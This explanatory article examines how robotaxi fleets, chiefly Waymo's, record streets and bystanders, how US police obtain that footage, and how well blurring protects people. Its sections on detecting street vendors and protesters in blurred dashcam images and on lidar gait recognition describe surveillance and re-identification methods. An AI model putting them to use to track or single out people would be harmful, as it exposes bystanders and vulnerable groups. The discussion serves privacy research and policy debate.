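# Autonomous vehicle fleets as surveillance networks, and the rules for their operators

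## What autonomous vehicles record and how police can get it

Autonomous vehicles are cars, trucks, delivery robots and drones that steer themselves. To do this, they record their surroundings, including anyone who happens to be on the street. The fleet operator, the company that runs the vehicles and holds their data, builds up an archive of public places as a by-product, and police in the United States ask for parts of it. Whether a fleet meant to carry passengers or parcels also works as a surveillance network depends on how much the archive contains and how easily police can get it.

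In Los Angeles, a driver hit a pedestrian and fled. A robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers summon with an app, filmed the scene but was not involved in the collision. It belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Los Angeles Police Department obtained the video and posted a short clip on YouTube to ask the public to identify the driver. The clip still bore the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The people recorded in the street were neither the robotaxi's riders nor its owners.

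### The path of a recording

A robotaxi observes a scene like that one with several kinds of sensors. Its cameras take color images. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a pedestrian appears as a shape at a measured distance. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects, even in rain and snow. Exterior microphones pick up sirens, and Waymo (2026) writes in its August 2026 privacy policy that it has safeguards to limit their collection of human voices. A detective will mostly want the camera images because they show faces, clothing and license plates.

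Most Waymos are still Jaguar I-Pace cars with up to 29 cameras. In May 2026, Waymo opened a newer minivan, the Ojai, to selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides*, 2026), but the fleet had only about 300 of them in August (ChinaTechNews, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026). When it presented the Ojai's sensor system, Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with a view of up to 500 meters. Electrek gives the same camera and lidar counts. InsideEVs' *Waymo's Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* gives 16 cameras, but only 13 fits Waymo's (2026) statement in a February post on the hardware that the new system uses less than half as many cameras as the old one. The new system does not necessarily record less. Each new camera has 17 megapixels,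 and Waymo says it uses fewer because sharper cameras can cover the same surroundings.

The outward-facing cameras record streets and bystanders (exterior footage), and other cameras face the seats and record the riders (cabin footage). Waymo records cabin video during trips, but it records audio only while a rider is on a call with support staff or has switched the microphones on.

The car's software processes the images almost as fast as they arrive. It marks out cars, cyclists, pedestrians and lanes, estimates where each moving object will go and picks a path. After that, the car no longer needs the images for the drive and could in principle delete them. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research, recommends a similar approach, in which the vehicle itself would reduce each image to labeled regions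 such as road, car and person, or obscure the people in it, so that the raw video never reached the company. The survey leaves open whether a car can do so without driving worse.

Operators keep more than that. The Los Angeles clip came from ordinary, legible video that was still stored after the trip. Waymo does not state in its privacy policy what share of its exterior footage it stores. A mobile connection can carry only a small part of what a dozen or more high-resolution cameras produce, so most of the footage presumably stays on the vehicle until the company copies it or newer video overwrites it.

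Waymo's cars send some camera footage to staff live. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo's filing with California's transport regulator, describes who watches it. If a trip stops unexpectedly, staff on the Remote Assistance or Event Response teams check the camera feeds to find out why. Rider Support agents can use the cameras to guide a rider with a disability to the car. An agent who sees a rider commit an apparent crime during a trip ends the ride and calls 911. FindLaw notes that employees can also view footage afterward, though it is less clear which employees may open an old recording or whose approval they need.

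Waymo does not commit to a set retention period (the time an operator keeps a recording before deleting it). It commits only to keeping personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary" for its purposes. Uber, which runs sensor-equipped cars to gather data for its self-driving partners, says in *Data collection* that it stores the data for as long as training requires, but training has no obvious end.

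### Why operators keep street video

Operators have reason to record broadly and delete late, because nobody can tell in advance which minute of video will matter. Driving software learns from examples, and it lacks examples of rare events. A developer can film a thousand ordinary left turns in a day but wait months for a mattress to fall off a truck. Curran and colleagues describe the industry's method as find-and-fix: when a new kind of crash turns up, developers add data about it and improve the model. Under that method, any extra hour of video might contain the next useful failure. Engineers also test new software in simulation before they let it drive, and recorded scenes are a natural source of material for those tests. Video can also serve as evidence after a crash, since a robotaxi has no driver who could testify. Waymo lists collisions, disputes and the defense of legal claims among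 its reasons for using and keeping data.

Waymo's cameras are meant to show whether the light is red or a person at the curb is about to step into the road, not who that person is. Waymo's help page *Cameras inside the car* says that the company's systems "are not designed to use this data to identify individual people". *Law enforcement guidelines*, from the self-driving truck company Aurora, makes a similar statement about Aurora's ordinary business. Both statements are believable, because a vehicle doesn't need to know a pedestrian's name to avoid hitting him. But they describe only what the companies do with the images. Waymo tells European readers that the data may include faces and license plates, and the Los Angeles police have used a clip for identification.

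The difference in purpose also meant that, at least early on, companies overlooked bystanders. For *Watch out for self-driving cars* (2019), Axios asked half a dozen carmakers and technology companies how long they kept footage and who had access to it. The few that replied offered no specifics about bystanders. The industry's privacy principles at the time covered a car's occupants but not the people around it.

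### How police obtain the recordings

An officer who wants a recording can ask for it or use legal process, meaning any formal legal demand for data. Forms of legal process differ in who must approve them and how much the officer must show. Uber's *Guidelines for United States Law Enforcement* (2026) describes most of these forms as they apply to ride-hailing accounts under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the federal statute that limits what companies may disclose about their users.

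| Route | Who approves | What police must show |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary handover | The company | Nothing, if no law forbids the disclosure |
| Emergency disclosure | The company | Danger of death or serious injury, and no time to obtain legal process |
| Subpoena | An authorized agency, a grand jury or a court; usually no judge beforehand | Relevance to an inquiry |
| Court order under the act | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
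| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, with a description of what police will search and seize |

Police can get an Uber account holder's name, phone number and payment method with a subpoena. They need a court order for trip records and a search warrant for GPS locations and the text of messages. Uber notes that in California and Utah, police need a warrant for trip records too. In an emergency, Uber may choose to disclose any of this data, but it limits the disclosure to what the emergency requires. Police can also send a preservation request, which needs no judge's approval and obliges the company to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while an officer applies for the necessary subpoena, court order or warrant.

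Congress wrote these rules for customers with accounts, which bystanders don't have. Uber treats some records, such as recordings of support calls and a driver's complaint history, as its own business records that fall outside the act, and it releases them on a subpoena. An operator could treat street video the same way, and then no judge would review the request beforehand. Aurora has a stricter policy, though it can change it. Outside emergencies, it releases sensor data only on a search warrant or similar compulsory order, and it rejects vague or overbroad requests. Whether the Constitution requires a warrant regardless of company policy depends in part on the third-party doctrine, the US rule that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a company.

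In 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that the company would challenge, limit or reject requests without valid legal process, such as a warrant or court order. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* and Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* both presented this in their headlines as a demand for warrants. The standard she described is weaker, since a judge can sign a court order without finding probable cause, and a subpoena is also valid legal process. Waymo's privacy policy is looser still, reserving the right to disclose personal information to comply with a "governmental request", and to protect the safety of its customers or others where the law permits. The second ground leaves room for emergency disclosure and perhaps for purely voluntary disclosure.

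Police requests for street video also tend to be reverse requests, in which police give a place and time and ask who or what was there, rather than naming a person or account as in an ordinary demand for records. A 2019 collision in the Phoenix area led to a reverse request to Google. A passing Waymo had filmed the suspect's car but not its license plate, Voice Media Group reported, so the investigator drafted a geofence warrant, an order for Google to reveal which of its account holders had been in the area. A judge granted it the same day.

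### When a fleet becomes a surveillance network

A single clip of a hit-and-run can serve as evidence, but scattered clips form a surveillance network only when coverage, retention, searchability and access are combined. These depend on one another. A fleet that passes every corner hourly but erases its recordings each night is of little use to a detective a week later, and a year of stored video is nearly useless to someone who cannot find the right minute in it.

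Coverage, the share of a city's streets and hours that the cameras record, depends first on the number of vehicles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had about 4,000 in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By October 2026 the service ran in 15 US metropolitan areas, and Waymo planned to expand next to places including Canada, Japan and several European countries (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

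The vehicles are far from evenly spread. Waymo doesn't publish a breakdown by city, but Bloomberg estimated one, which Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduced at the start of September:

| Area | Vehicles | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
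| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

Smaller fleets ran in Orlando, Houston, San Antonio, Denver and other cities. On these figures, Los Angeles had roughly three Waymos per square kilometer, San Francisco fewer than one and a half, and Phoenix about one for every two square kilometers. Expanding the service area can spread the cameras more thinly even as a fleet grows. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) across five areas, including Los Angeles and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Ride counts understate how much street the cameras record, because the cars also need their exterior cameras when driving empty. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and its cars drove nearly half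 their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

How long an operator keeps its data determines how far back an investigator can look. Crimes often come to light days or weeks later, and a preservation request can preserve only the data the operator still has when it receives the request.

Searchability is how easily someone can find one event in the archive. Under UK data protection law, people can request footage in which a Waymo may have caught them. Waymo's request form promises a blurred clip of about 30 seconds from the time and location they supply, and warns that precision about both is critical. So the company can look up exterior footage by place and time, which is also how a detective would ask for it. The form gives no sign that Waymo can search by face or license plate. Searching by plate is routine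 with license-plate readers, which are cameras with software that logs the time and place of each passing plate. Making a vehicle's footage searchable this way would mostly take software, which an operator, or the police once they hold the video, could run on old recordings. Curran and colleagues see the greater danger in an operator pooling its vehicles' recordings, because video from many cars could show a person's movements across a city, while one car's video shows a few seconds.

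Access covers who can get the recordings, what they must show to get them, and whether anyone else finds out. Some companies publish transparency reports, which list the number of government requests and how the company responded, so outsiders can judge how often police ask. The other check is notifying the people concerned, but this hardly works for street video. Uber may tell its users about a police request. Aurora's policy is to notify affected individuals unless it has no contact information for them, and it will almost never have any for someone who was walking past a truck.

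## How much of a city a fleet sees, and whether blurring hides people

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 82.4 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. Whether one of them recorded a given person depends on which streets the cars drove on and when, which these totals do not show. Researchers know more about the movements of ordinary taxis, which travel around a city in much the same way, because they have had access to records of individual trips.

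### How many cars it takes to cover the streets

O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, asked how many taxis a city would have to fit with sensors to scan its streets in a day. They were interested in detecting air pollution and potholes, not in police work. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, uses taxi trips from nine cities, including New York (Manhattan only), San Francisco, Singapore and Beijing. The researchers matched each trip to a map divided into street segments roughly a block long. They had GPS traces of the routes for the Chinese cities, but only pickup and drop-off points for the others, where they filled in a likely route.

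They also built a simple model of a taxi that drives to a random destination by the shortest route, then picks another, favoring places it has visited often. That preference makes a few streets very busy and leaves many nearly empty, as in the real Manhattan data. A model taxi that turns at random at every corner does not produce this pattern.

Once they knew how busy each segment was, they could estimate the share of segments that a fleet covers in a day:

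$$C \approx 1 - \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S}(1-p_i)^{B N_V}$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of segments, $N_V$ is the number of taxis and $B$ is the average number of segments a taxi drives in a day, so the fleet makes $B N_V$ passes a day. The share of those passes that falls on segment $i$ is $p_i$. One pass misses the segment with probability $1-p_i$, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^{B N_V}$. Averaging this over the segments gives the share that no taxi drove, and coverage is one minus that share. The formula treats passes as independent. They aren't, because a taxi on one block will probably drive the next one too, but the formula still fits the taxi data well.

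It also explains why adding taxis brings diminishing returns. Beijing's taxis each drove about 245 street segments a day, so 211 of them made some 52,000 passes. A street that gets one in every 10,000 passes had under a 1% chance of being missed by every taxi that day. A street that gets one in every million had about a 5% chance of being visited at all, and doubling the fleet would raise that only to 10%.

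In Manhattan, 10 taxis typically cover a third of the streets in a day and 30 cover half, but covering 85% takes more than 1,000, according to MIT News' *Taking a city's pulse with moveable sensors*. O'Keeffe and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* that 132 to 227 taxis covered half of the street segments in each of four Chinese cities, and that covering 80% took six to ten times as many.

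These percentages count only streets that at least one taxi in the data used. Streets that no taxi used were rare in Manhattan, but they made up about a quarter of San Francisco's network and roughly half of the network in the Chinese cities. Eighty percent of the streets Beijing's taxis used is therefore only about 40% of its mapped streets. The data also omit driving by empty taxis, which makes the percentages understate coverage. That omission would be large for Waymo, whose cars drive many empty miles.

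Other studies found the same unevenness. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) describes one in which 120 taxis covered 80% of downtown Rome within 24 hours, and another in which 100 taxis reached much of Porto at certain times but did not pass often enough for some monitoring tasks. According to research cited in *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024), about 500 taxis can cover 90% of San Francisco's road segments, though unevenly. Waymo has more than twice that many cars in the area, but it spreads them well beyond the city. For pollution sensors on Shanghai taxis, *High Resolution On-Road Air Pollution Using a Large Taxi-Based Mobile Sensor Network* reports a median of only 1.3 data points per road segment and an average of 4.9, which a few busy roads pulled up.

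O'Keeffe and colleagues worried that taxis would neglect poor districts, so they compared how often taxis drove each street with local household income. They found only weak correlations, which were positive in New York (0.31) and Chicago (0.22) and negative in San Francisco (−0.24). Streets that taxis avoid are a problem for measuring pollution, but bystanders who don't want to be filmed might prefer them.

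The larger problem with applying these results to criminal investigations is that a street counts as "covered" if a taxi drove it at least once that day. A taxi that passes at nine in the morning doesn't record a burglary at five. O'Keeffe and colleagues also tested a stricter standard, a pass in each of three eight-hour windows, though even that is much too coarse for most crimes. Under this standard, covering a third of Manhattan took about 100 taxis instead of 10, and covering half took 355 instead of 30.

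### What a coordinated fleet could see

A robotaxi operator chooses routes for its whole fleet, unlike taxi drivers, who each choose their own. Wang and Feng (2026), in *RoboSense*, simulated an operator that uses this control to monitor traffic. Their model district has 25 intersections 400 meters apart, and they divided its streets into 80-meter cells, about the distance over which they expect a car to perceive traffic. A cell counts as observed while a robotaxi is in it. They first ran the simulation with routes based almost entirely on travel time, then gave more and more weight to coverage.

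| Robotaxis' share of traffic | Cells observed, fast routes | Vehicles observed, fast routes | Cells observed, routes chosen for coverage | Vehicles observed, routes chosen for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 8% | 25% | 11% | 32% |
| 10% | 14% | 42% | 19% | 53% |

The robotaxis observe a much larger share of the vehicles than of the cells, presumably because traffic bunches up at red lights and the robotaxis wait in the same queues. Unlike the taxi results, these figures are averages over time. When robotaxis make up a tenth of the traffic, they observe about two in five vehicles at a typical moment.

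When robotaxis took detours to cover more of the city, their average trip took about 44% longer at a 2% share. Wang and Feng also ran a version in which robotaxis could choose only among the shortest routes. At a 10% share, coverage still rose from about 14% to 15% of cells, and the average trip became about 5% faster at the best setting, because better traffic data improved the predictions used for routing. An operator might therefore spread out its cars for reasons unrelated to surveillance and record more of the city as a result.

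Real fleets are much less dense than most of the simulated ones. In the 10% scenario, the software routed about 142 robotaxis at a time in a district about two kilometers across, roughly ten times the density of Waymos in Los Angeles. By the same calculation, even the 2% scenario is about twice as dense as Los Angeles. The simulated cars also detect everything in their cell, whereas a delivery van can hide a pedestrian from a real car. Wang and Feng counted only vehicles, not pedestrians.

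### The chance of catching one event

How likely is a fleet to record a particular event? The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose fleet cars pass a spot six times an hour on average, at random times, and each has the spot in view for 10 seconds. Someone spends two minutes there breaking into a parked car. A fleet car records at least part of this if its view of the spot begins during the break-in or up to 10 seconds before it, a span of 130 seconds. If the cars arrive independently, the chance that at least one does so is

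$$1 - e^{-6 \times 130/3600} \approx 19\%$$

If a person waits two minutes for a bus at the same spot on each of 20 days, the fleet records them on about four of those days on average. The chance that it records them at least once is about 99%.

The cars have the spot in view for only 60 seconds in each hour, less than 2% of the time. The chance of recording the break-in is much higher because the break-in lasts much longer than a car's view. The chance of recording something instantaneous, like the moment of impact in a hit-and-run, is under 2%. A recording of the break-in would usually cover 10 seconds or less of the two minutes, and might show only a man standing beside a car.

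The first of these results depends on the size of the fleet, and the retention period determines how much of the footage an investigator can still use. The figures in the table apply if the 20 days are consecutive and a detective asks for the footage at the end of them.

| Passes per hour | Chance of recording a two-minute event | Days with a recording, if the operator keeps all 20 | Days with a recording, if it keeps only the last 5 |
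|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 19% | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 35% | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 66% | 13.2 | 3.3 |

Waymo's planned fivefold growth would raise six passes an hour to thirty if every new car worked the same streets, though many will go to new cities. The chance of recording an event grows more slowly than the fleet, because some of the extra cars record an event that another car has already caught. Short retention protects someone who regularly waits at the same bus stop quite well, even from a large fleet. Thirty passes an hour with five days of storage leave fewer days on which that person was recorded than six passes with twenty days of storage. A break-in happens on a single day, so any footage of it is available only while the archive still holds that day.

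Assuming random arrivals overstates how many events the fleet records. Robotaxis bunch up behind traffic lights and outside stadiums, and two cars in a row record nearly the same moment, so the same number of passes captures fewer separate events. The results of O'Keeffe and colleagues also suggest that a rate of six passes an hour on an avenue is a poor guide to the rate on the side street around the corner, which might get one pass a day.

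### What remains after blurring

Operators whose fleets record people could at least make them unrecognizable. In *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery*, Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 25,232,608 dashcam pictures from New York City, mostly taken in the second half of 2023. The pictures came from Nexar, a dashcam maker, and averaged 3,444 every 15 minutes across about 350 square miles, or about ten per square mile. The researchers could not check whether Nexar had selected them at random.

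Most street-image services blur faces and license plates, while Nexar blurs a rectangle over each pedestrian's whole body. To find out what this leaves exposed, Franchi and colleagues acted as an authority, such as the police, looking for street vendors and delivery workers. About three quarters of New York's mobile food vendors have no permit, so an inspector who knows where they set up can do them a lot of harm without knowing their names.

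To find food trucks, the researchers first ran an existing AI model that answers questions about pictures on some 500,000 images. About 70% of the images it identified as showing a food truck did show one. People then checked 2,000 of those images by hand, and the researchers used them to train a smaller, faster detector. Labeling took four hours and training took 44. The detector then processed all 25 million images in 36 hours on a single graphics processor and flagged 196,183. At a stricter setting, 90% of its detections on test images were correct, but it found only half of the trucks.

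They compared the stricter detections with the city's records of food-truck violations. The median violation was 127 feet from the nearest detection. This shows that the images indicate where an inspector would find trucks. It doesn't show that a dashcam had photographed the truck that got the ticket, since food trucks return to the same busy corners for months.

They skipped the training for delivery workers. The first model did poorly with terms like "food delivery worker", so they prompted it with a description of bike riders with a box on their back, and mapped where these riders gathered around lunchtime. About 70% of a sample of 500 detections were correct. They also used the method to pick out nurses, protesters, police officers, dog owners and people in religious dress.

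The method misses many pictures of food trucks. Franchi and colleagues checked 200 pictures in which the first model had detected no food truck, and three of them contained one. At that rate, the model missed about 377,000 pictures in the whole archive, nearly twice as many as the trained detector flagged. Three pictures are a weak basis for such an estimate, but even if it is right, a vendor whose truck stands on the same corner every day can't count on being missed, because the software has many chances to detect the truck.

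The experiment shows that software can find members of a group without recognizing anyone. It cannot show whether blurring protects an individual, a question Franchi and colleagues expressly left out. Their evidence on re-identification (linking a blurred or unnamed recording back to a particular person) comes from other sources, including a 2014 Quebec case in which Google Street View had blurred a woman's face but left her license plate and home address visible. The court found that others could identify her from such details. Blurring the plate as well would help, but a plate-reader database that logged the same car at the same corner could supply the missing number.

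Franchi and colleagues also cite a 2013 analysis of the movements of 1.5 million people, in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. In that data, the points were already grouped by person, though without names. The four blurred pictures in the bus-stop illustration are less identifying, because someone would first have to establish that they all show the same person, and four pictures from one bus stop reveal less than four from different places. The coat, the hour and a folding bike might or might not be enough to connect the pictures.

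Viewers can still infer what heavier blurring is meant to hide. In one of Nexar's images, a traffic officer's neon vest shows through the rectangle covering the officer, and in another the surroundings reveal a farmers' market. Hiding more of each picture also makes it less useful for research. Franchi and colleagues instead call for tools that would identify what a viewer could infer from the whole scene and hide that information.

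How well blurring protects bystanders also depends on which copy the operator blurs. In a 2026 case, Waymo gave San Francisco police blurred footage, which protects bystanders from whoever receives that copy. But if the operator keeps the original, police can get it with a search warrant. Blurring on the vehicle would prevent this, but Curran and colleagues found in 2024 that most writing on privacy in autonomous vehicles consisted of legal arguments, and that few researchers had worked on technical protections of this kind.

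### Recognizing people by their walk

Blurring the camera images also leaves the lidar recordings untouched. A lidar point cloud does not show a face clearly, but it captures the shape of a body and how it moves. Researchers have long tried to recognize people by their gait, the way they walk. Typically, software compares a recording of an unknown walker with recordings of known people and picks the closest match.

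Early lidar was poorly suited to recognizing people by their gait. Sadeghzadehyazdi, Batabyal and colleagues (2019), in *Glidar3DJ*, fitted a skeleton to the body in each lidar frame, but the images were so coarse and noisy that many skeletons came out wrong. Matching improved after the researchers corrected them. Shen, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *LidarGait*, recorded people with a lidar and an ordinary camera, and converted each point cloud into a depth map, an image in which every pixel holds a distance. Lidar keeps the body's three-dimensional structure, which a camera flattens. Their method beat camera-based gait recognition by a wide margin, and they concluded that lidar is the better sensor for gait recognition outdoors.

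Han, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Gait Recognition in Large-scale Free Environment via Single LiDAR*, moved closer to street conditions by recording people walking freely in real public places, where crowds partly hid them and some carried things. A robotaxi's lidar would face these difficulties too. It would also be moving, might have the walker in view for only a few seconds, and would get few laser returns from a distant pedestrian.

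The number of candidates matters even more. In a gait experiment, the software picks a person out of the people in its dataset, while a detective would be searching a city. If the software wrongly matched only one stranger in a thousand, searching an archive of 100,000 passersby would still produce about 100 false matches and, at best, one correct one. Police would also need a recording of the suspect's walk, and they are far more likely to have video than a point cloud. *SpheriGait* (2024), which presents another lidar method, cites work from the same year on matching lidar recordings of a walk to camera recordings.

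Gait recognition is more promising for the smaller job of linking the blurred pictures from the bus stop. The software would only have to decide whether the same person stood there at about the same hour on four mornings, rather than search a whole city. With so few candidates, even mediocre gait recognition could be useful, and a fifth recording of the same walk at a front door might reveal the person's name. None of these gait experiments tested this from a moving car. Still, an operator that deleted its video but kept the point clouds would have no good grounds for calling the remaining data anonymous.

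## Waymo street footage in police investigations

In the cases on public record, police have wanted ordinary video from Waymo that a detective can watch, rather than data on how a person walks. The first requests came from Mesa and Chandler, two suburbs of Phoenix. Both departments have used Waymo video since the company arrived in the area in 2016, according to *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases*, a 2022 report by the local television station ABC15. However, the station doesn't date its examples, and the earliest case with a firm date is from 2019.

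### The first cases in Arizona

In one of ABC15's examples, the Waymo still had an employee at the wheel, who honked at a motorcyclist. The car later pulled into a parking lot, where the rider walked up and lifted his shirt to show a gun. Waymo contacted the Mesa police but released the video only through its usual procedure, which Sergeant Chuck Trapani described as a search warrant signed by a judge. The rider pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and got 18 months' probation, and Trapani credits the video with the conviction. Some shopkeepers and homeowners hand over their recordings when an officer asks, so police had a harder time getting video from Waymo than from many other camera owners.

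The 2019 case is the hit-and-run that led to the geofence warrant to Google. On April 12, a black Jeep Patriot hit a 32-year-old cyclist in a Chandler bike lane and left him in critical condition. A home security camera recorded the Jeep but not a legible plate, and police ruled out every Jeep Patriot they could find nearby. Detective Brandon Ynclan drafted a warrant to Waymo on May 7, according to Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies' Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020). He asked for video from any Waymo minivan that had been inside a particular square mile between 6:00 and 6:30 on the evening of the crash, and told the company to look mainly for a black Jeep Patriot.

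Because this was a reverse request, Waymo had to do part of the detective's job by working out which of its vans had been in the square mile and then finding a matching Jeep in their video. It sent a clip on May 22, so it had kept street video from an ordinary drive for more than three weeks. This is one of the few public clues to how long Waymo stores such footage.

The clip showed the Jeep passing the Waymo, but the Jeep's plate was again illegible. It gave police a second sighting of the Jeep, whose make and color they already knew. They suspended the case that November for lack of leads. Google had still not answered the geofence warrant when the newspaper published its story.

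### San Francisco's training guide and the first count of warrants

In May 2022, Vice's *San Francisco Police Are Using Driverless Cars as Mobile Surveillance Cameras* published the San Francisco Police Department's three-page guide for officers dealing with autonomous vehicles. Most of the guide covers practical matters such as what to do when a car with nobody in the driver's seat breaks a traffic rule. In two bullet points under the heading "Investigations", the department wrote that autonomous vehicles record continuously and "have the potential to help with investigative leads", and that investigators had already used such footage several times.

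The department did not answer Vice's questions about when and how often. The passages Vice quoted from the guide concern recordings and do not suggest that officers could watch a live feed.

A year later, Bloomberg's reporters reviewed court records in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. They found nine search warrants for Waymo footage and one for footage from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The crimes included a homicide, hit-and-runs, burglaries, aggravated assaults, a fatal collision and an attempted kidnapping. Bloomberg Law published the findings in June 2023 as *Self-Driving Car Footage Gives Police Controversial New Tool* (2023), and The Star ran a longer version as *Eyes everywhere* (2023).

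In a 2022 attempted kidnapping case in Mesa, a teenager said that her phone had died as she was trying to get into a Waymo she had hailed, and that a man had offered to charge it and then tried to force her into his own vehicle. Detective Trisha Jackson remembered a flyer from her department saying that self-driving cars might have useful video, so she contacted Waymo, which explained how to get a warrant. The footage contradicted the teenager's account. Jackson saw no evidence of a crime and closed the case sooner than she otherwise would have. Police cite cases like this to argue that the recordings can clear people as well as convict them.

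Officers investigating a San Francisco hit-and-run were watching video from a Nest home security camera when they noticed a Waymo driving past the scene. Fixed cameras can show a detective that a robotaxi was at a scene and when, which solves one of the practical problems with a moving fleet. The detective can then request a few minutes of video from one car instead of half an hour from every Waymo within a square mile.

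San Francisco police got a warrant in 2022 for footage that might help with a string of residential burglaries. In two burglary warrants, officers noted that Waymo blurs faces and license plates, which they called "fogging", and asked for an accurate copy instead.

Evidence of how much the footage helped is mixed and incomplete. In *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels*, Schneier (2023) quotes a Bloomberg report that police collected footage soon after getting the warrant in every case Bloomberg reviewed. In a few cases, police or lawyers said the footage had played no part or had been a formality. In several others, the reporters could not determine whether it was used in the prosecution.

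### The warrant in the killing of Ahmed Yusufi

The homicide is the best documented of Bloomberg's cases. In late 2021, someone shot and killed Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver, in a botched robbery between his shifts in San Francisco. Detectives collected video from nearby surveillance cameras and concluded that the killer had probably been in a gray Dodge Charger. They also noticed several Waymos driving by around the same time.

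Sergeant Phillip Gordon drafted a search warrant for hours of footage the Waymos had recorded that morning. He could not name a particular Waymo that had passed the Charger, but wrote that there was probable cause to believe "the Waymo vehicles driving around the area" had video of the suspects' car, the suspects, the crime scene and possibly the victims.

He argued that Waymos were nearby at about the right time and record everything around them, so their recordings probably show something relevant. The first premise was better than a guess, because detectives had seen the cars on video, and the police department's own guide told officers the second. His conclusion is weaker, because a nearby car can miss a shooting by being one block away or passing two minutes early. If a passing car has a given spot in view for about 10 seconds, as in the earlier illustration, almost all of several hours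 of video will show people unconnected to the crime.

A judge quickly approved the warrant, and Waymo provided footage. A lawyer involved in the case told Bloomberg that none of the Waymos had filmed the Charger, and prosecutors did not use the video. A court convicted Clifford Stokes of the murder in 2023.

The failed search does not make the warrant improper, because probable cause means a fair probability, and police often search places that turn out to be empty. It is more troubling that the same argument applies so widely. In 2021 it took some luck for Waymos to be driving past a murder scene, but San Francisco and its surroundings now have more than 1,200 of them. An officer could truthfully write that Waymos were "driving around the area" of almost any crime committed downtown in the daytime. If judges accept that sentence alone, police can search the fleet's archive in nearly every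 investigation there. A judge could instead require evidence that a particular car passed a particular place at the right moment, which Gordon had but did not have to rely on. *Chatrie v. United States* bears on the separate question of whether the Constitution requires such evidence.

### Footage requests since 2025

When the Los Angeles police published their hit-and-run video in April 2025, they also showed the public anyone else who was in the street. Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are the Newest Mass Surveillance Tool of Law Enforcement* says the department obtained the video with a warrant. That would match the earlier cases, but the article is careless elsewhere, and 404 Media says only that police "obtained" the video.

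In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed to turn near Arizona State University in Tempe. Another car then struck the rider, who later died in a hospital, and the driver of that car reportedly fled. Boing Boing covered the crash in *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Waymo said that its cameras had recorded the incident and that it had given police the fleeing car's license plate, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. Police in Chandler had lacked that information in 2019.

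Waymo has not always been so forthcoming, even when its own car was the one that got hit. In November 2026, The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) described several investigations in the Phoenix area from police records:

- In Chandler in 2023, someone hit a Waymo carrying two passengers and drove off. One passenger photographed the license plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video, never received it, and let the case go inactive.
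- In Tempe the same year, an SUV rear-ended a Waymo with a safety driver aboard. Police followed up twice and suspended the case a month later without the video.
- In Mesa in 2024, an SUV backed into a Waymo. A company representative cited privacy, identified the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV and said he had no authority to decide about pressing charges. The officer closed the case on the spot.
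- In Phoenix later that year, a truck hit an empty Waymo and fled. Waymo's roadside specialist told the officer that the cameras "capture a lot" but that he couldn't access them, and that people above him were in charge of the footage. The case file ends with the officer's hope that the video would reveal more.

Of 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the area between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs. Per mile driven, that is 2.4 times the rate for other drivers in the county, though Waymo says this may be because it reports crashes more consistently than they do.

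In all four cases, officers seem to have asked for the video without a warrant, so Waymo's policy would explain why they got no response. Getting a warrant takes time, and officers may not think a dented bumper is worth it. Whether police obtain footage therefore depends partly on how much they care about the crime. That is reasonable for bystanders' privacy, though irritating for a passenger whose taxi was hit.

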